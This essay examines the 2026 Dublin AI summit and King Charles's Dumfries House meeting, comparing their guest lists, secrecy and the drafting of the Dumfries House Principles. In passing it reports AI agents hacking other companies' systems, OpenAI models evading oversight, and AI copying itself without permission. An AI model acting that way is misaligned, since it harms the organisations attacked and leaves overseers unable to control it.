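The government did not publish a guest list. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment organised the summit. *International AI Summit 2026*, its save-the-date notice, told readers to expect official invitations and to send queries to the department. The department presumably managed the list, but the notice does not explain who would choose the guests or by what criteria. The notice listed the expected guests as chief executives, investors, multinationals, public sector leaders and media. Only people with a business could apply to show their work in an exhibition.

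The missing guest list may matter more than the lopsided agenda. With 45 speaking slots and 1,500 guests, at least 97% of those present never spoke from the stage. Officials from several member states were expected in Dublin that week, and a company that wanted to discuss the Digital Omnibus with them could do so informally. Such conversations are normal and often useful, but without a guest list, outsiders could not find out whether data protection campaigners had the same opportunity.

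### What came out of Dublin

Many executives spoke, and some of the most prominent speakers asked for more regulation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted compulsory "emergency brakes" on AI systems in critical infrastructure and a legal duty to report incidents that AI agents cause, according to Diario Extra. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called recent cases of agents hacking other companies' systems "early warning shots". The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that he backed a standards body that could test systems and adapt faster than legislation, and wanted the industry to bring in experts on containment from biology and nuclear power.

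Counting speakers' employers is therefore a poor way to predict what they will say, though it may be a better guide to what they leave out. Both men were talking about systems that act without permission, the danger that made headlines that summer. A speaker from IHREC would more likely have raised systems that discriminate while doing exactly what their owner wants.

European governments also signed a Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence, promising to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep control of their data and AI. TechCentral.ie's *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* complains that the text does not define sovereignty or name the country Europe depends on, and that Italy and Spain did not sign. According to the article, Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister for AI, signed the declaration and then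 introduced the morning's keynote speaker, Smith of Microsoft.

If it happened in that order, nothing said from the stage can have changed the text. The text does not seem to favour the American companies either. UA.News reports that it provides for financial support for European AI developers, and suggests that firms relying on cloud services from outside the EU could face more regulatory pressure. The 37 business slots therefore included companies with opposite interests, such as Mistral, which would welcome these measures, and Amazon, which would not.
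Counting them all as "industry" hides that difference. The public record does not show whether any of them saw a draft.

A month later, on 13 November, the EU's heads of government met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* names two outsiders who were to brief them: Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. Two people cannot represent a continent, but the leaders had arranged to hear from a scientist as well as an executive, which was more than the October agenda offered.

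### Who went to Dumfries House

The Ditchley Foundation organised the King's meeting, which took place on 17 September at Dumfries House, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The organisers had not announced the event when Politico broke the story early that month. Stan noted that the names then circulating came from one anonymous source and that no guest had confirmed them. Il Foglio's *AI goes to court* (2026) reported that there was still no final list the day before the meeting, so it pieced together four names from the New York Times and The Times.

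Press reports identify six guests. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* names Hassabis; Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia; Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief; and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. NDTV Profit (2026) adds Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Anthropic sent Tino Cuéllar, its head of global affairs, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

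The press did not name the other guests, who numbered about 24, or four-fifths of the total. Neither the news coverage nor Ditchley's December statement includes a full list, though Ditchley's website has a group photograph. Buckingham Palace confirmed that someone represented China but gave no details. That person could have been a diplomat, an executive or a professor, and the significance of their attendance would differ in each case. For the Bletchley Park meeting, the British government did publish the names of the organisations it invited, though only the day before.

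The same few companies sent people to both meetings and to Buckingham Palace in December, but not always the same kind of people.

| Company | Dumfries House, September | Dublin, October | Buckingham Palace, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chair | Demis Hassabis | Demis Hassabis |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, finance chief | Sarah Friar | George Osborne, head of OpenAI for Countries |
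| Anthropic | Tino Cuéllar, head of global affairs | Took part, name not reported | Liam Booth-Smith, regional policy chief |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Took part, name not reported | Took part, without Huang |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Brad Smith, president | Took part, name not reported |

Of the company representatives named for September, Hassabis had the clearest contributory expertise in building AI models. He had run Google's AI work until August, when he stepped down to spend more time on policy, so his knowledge was also recent. Huang knows the chips better than almost anyone. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was a stranger choice. Just before the meeting, OpenAI had reported six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, for example by evading oversight. A finance chief would normally have to ask a safety researcher what went wrong.

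There was still a case for inviting her. Hassabis argued in December that safety research needed ten times the money and talent it had, and a finance chief has some influence over whether that happens, which a researcher does not. If the King wanted companies to change what they do, and not just explain it, he needed some people who control budgets. With 30 places he could have invited safety researchers too, and he may have, but the published names do not include anyone working in the field.

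By December two of the companies had sent people best known for British politics. Osborne is a former chancellor of the exchequer, and Booth-Smith was chief of staff to Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit. They would have known how to talk to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was also there, and that is probably the right skill for a reception to launch a finished text.

Benanti, by contrast, had no product to sell. Stan thought seating a Vatican adviser beside the man who sells most of the world's AI chips was deliberate. Benanti could claim to speak for the Catholic Church's more than one billion members, though they had not elected him. Pope Leo XIV and the King had expressed similar concerns. The Pope warned in May against letting a few people control AI, and the King told his guests that humanity "must remain sacred". Outsiders cannot tell how many other attendees had no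 commercial stake.

### Eleven weeks of drafting

A royal official had said that the King would not offer his own views, but the King opened the meeting by calling AI's development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He spoke of "existential dangers" if it fell into the wrong hands, and asked whether people did not need ways to control it before it was too late. He then asked the guests what fundamental principles should guide the technology. He may still have listened for the rest of the day, but he did more than a neutral chair would, and his choice of question had already shaped the answer.

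Huang spoke next and disagreed with part of the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently suggested that companies and countries might coordinate a slowdown. Huang thought each company should decide for itself when a product was safe enough to release, and hold it back until then. His speech and the King's were public, but the discussion that followed was private.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the ten principles "evolved through further confidential discussions" that the foundation facilitated. Ditchley published them on 4 December, eleven weeks after the first meeting, and the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace the same day.

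Under the more general principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and work for the good of humans and nature, and its gains and costs should be fairly spread. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), an article based partly on the BBC, reports more pointed ones. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Under another, only humans may decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and they must really decide rather than just sign off. The National quotes a passage that gives developers and the organisations using their systems "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

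The text also calls for international agreement on red lines, covering biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. Industry members of the EU's expert group had resisted the phrase "red lines" in 2019. Companies accepted it this time, but it was easier to accept because governments have to draw the lines, and no company has to stop doing anything until they agree. The accounts of the Principles mention prudence in developing the most advanced models, but not the coordinated slowdown that Amodei had suggested and Huang opposed. This looks like a compromise between them, though it might equally be that nobody proposed a slowdown after September.

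No company formally signed the Principles, which include no enforcement or duty to report progress. Royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping to draft them and by coming to the reception. That is a low bar compared with signing, which would have let a journalist later ask OpenAI which of the ten principles it was keeping. Osborne did say that OpenAI welcomed the Principles, which goes further than attending but commits the company to very little.

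It is also unclear who the other drafters were. The Associated Press mentions representatives of government and academia as well as the companies. Ditchley lists people from civil society and philanthropy among the guests at the Palace, but does not make clear whether they had helped to write the text or only attended the event. Several respected outsiders praised the result, including Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed it, and added that engineers would now have to settle who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and how to test and monitor it.

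### The case for the King and for privacy

James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, thinks the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power". Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute told the Associated Press that it works because an invitation to Buckingham Palace carries some cachet and because Britain, an early pioneer of AI, is not racing the United States and China for the lead. Gina Neff, of the publicly funded research group Responsible AI UK, made a similar case in *Amid growing AI fears, King Charles meets with industry leaders in Scotland* (Al-Kassab, 2026). She added that the chief executives hold very different views on safety, although the industry looks uniform from outside.

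The monarch's lack of formal power may be an advantage. He cannot fine a company, subpoena its emails or put its chief executive's words in a bill, so its representatives risk less by being frank with him than with a minister. He also doesn't face elections, so he won't repeat a guest's concessions in a campaign speech. The King had cultivated at least one guest for some time. In 2025 he handed Huang a copy of his speech about the dangers of AI.

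The best evidence of how strong this power is comes from who attended, and it is mixed. Huang and Hassabis went to Ayrshire, while Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently sent colleagues. Twelve days later Amodei went in person to the White House, where the president can do his company a great deal of good or harm. Huang then missed the December reception, though this may have had little to do with the Principles, since he had recently resigned from Nvidia, returned to it and faced a rough hearing in Congress. A royal invitation seems to get a company to send someone senior, but not necessarily the person in charge.

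The case for privacy rests partly on the Ditchley Foundation, which has run discussions on AI for about a decade. Its *AI and work* describes the guests at a February 2026 conference as "a carefully curated group" from business, government, science and civil society. Sessions take place under the foundation's own "Ditchley Rule". Before the Bletchley summit, it held a preparatory discussion with the University of California, Berkeley, that included Chinese participants. Few organisations can get Chinese and American specialists to talk about AI safety, and those that can will probably have to do so in private.

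Ditchley's usual guests, however, are not very geographically diverse. The Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* reports that participants in a 2025 conference on national security came mostly from the United States and Europe. That can be expected of a charity devoted to transatlantic relations, but a host that relies on its existing contacts will tend to miss people in Nairobi or São Paulo, and the Principles are meant to serve, in the King's words, "the entirety of humanity".

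The same conference page shows that outsiders can learn something from confidential talks. It reports near-unanimous agreement that AI would be transformative, without attributing the view to anyone. Ditchley's December statement includes nothing similar. It could have reported, for instance, that everyone readily accepted nine of the principles but argued for a month about the tenth. That would have told readers which principle the companies were least likely to keep, without making any participant answer for a remark.

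### Protests and the bill

Guests arriving in September could see giant anti-AI slogans that activists had written on nearby beaches. Al-Kassab reports that some of these activists had recently demonstrated against new data centres outside the Scottish Parliament. The protesters in Dublin also raised the subject of data centres a month later. The Principles state that AI should serve the environment, which has been one of the King's main interests for decades, and he may well have argued the protesters' case better than they could have from outside the meeting. But a resident who objects to a particular data centre wants to know about its water and electricity use, and a principle about harmony with nature is too general to decide a planning application.

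The December statement does not identify who paid for the meeting, the drafting or the reception. Ditchley says in general terms on its website that it depends on philanthropists, foundations and organisations that share its mission. If one of the technology companies is among them, that company helped fund the body that facilitated the drafting of principles for technology companies. If none is, Ditchley could remove the suspicion by saying so. The costs for 30 people cannot have been large. A government department organised the Dublin meeting, so taxpayers presumably paid for much of it, but published accounts would be needed to confirm this.

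### What outsiders could check

| | Dublin | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Irish government | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation |
| Guests | About 1,500 | About 30 |
| Guest list | Not published | Six names known from the press |
| Programme | Published in advance, with speakers | None published in advance |
| Discussion | On stage, with media present | Private after the opening speeches |
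| Result | A declaration that governments signed | Ten principles that nobody signed |

Publishing the programme exposed the Irish government to criticism, which was useful. The unions saw a problem in July and got a small change by October. Carolan could count the slots, and others can check her count. None of this was possible at Dumfries House, because a union could not have known about the meeting until a leak about nine days beforehand.

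Even so, a seat at Dumfries House was probably worth much more than a speaking slot in Dublin. The governments' declaration was ready before most of the Dublin speakers spoke, while at Dumfries House the King's guests, or some of them, wrote the text. If a civil society group had been offered a choice between five minutes on stage in Dublin and a place in Ditchley's confidential talks, it would have been wise to choose the talks, even though its members could never have checked what it did there.

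Both hosts could have disclosed more without losing what they valued. Ireland could have listed the organisations it invited, as Britain did in 2023, because the media were in the room and nobody needed secrecy to attend. Ditchley could have listed the organisations that took part in the drafting and still kept every remark confidential. The Chinese participant might have objected, but Ditchley could then have left out one name and said so.

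Who drafted the Principles may soon matter to more people. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in January 2027, and Burnham told MPs that he wants to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. His AI minister was at Dumfries House and he was at the Palace, so his officials may well use the ten Principles as a first draft. If they do, India, Brazil and South Africa will want to know who wrote them. The Chinese government will already know whether its own guest agreed to them.
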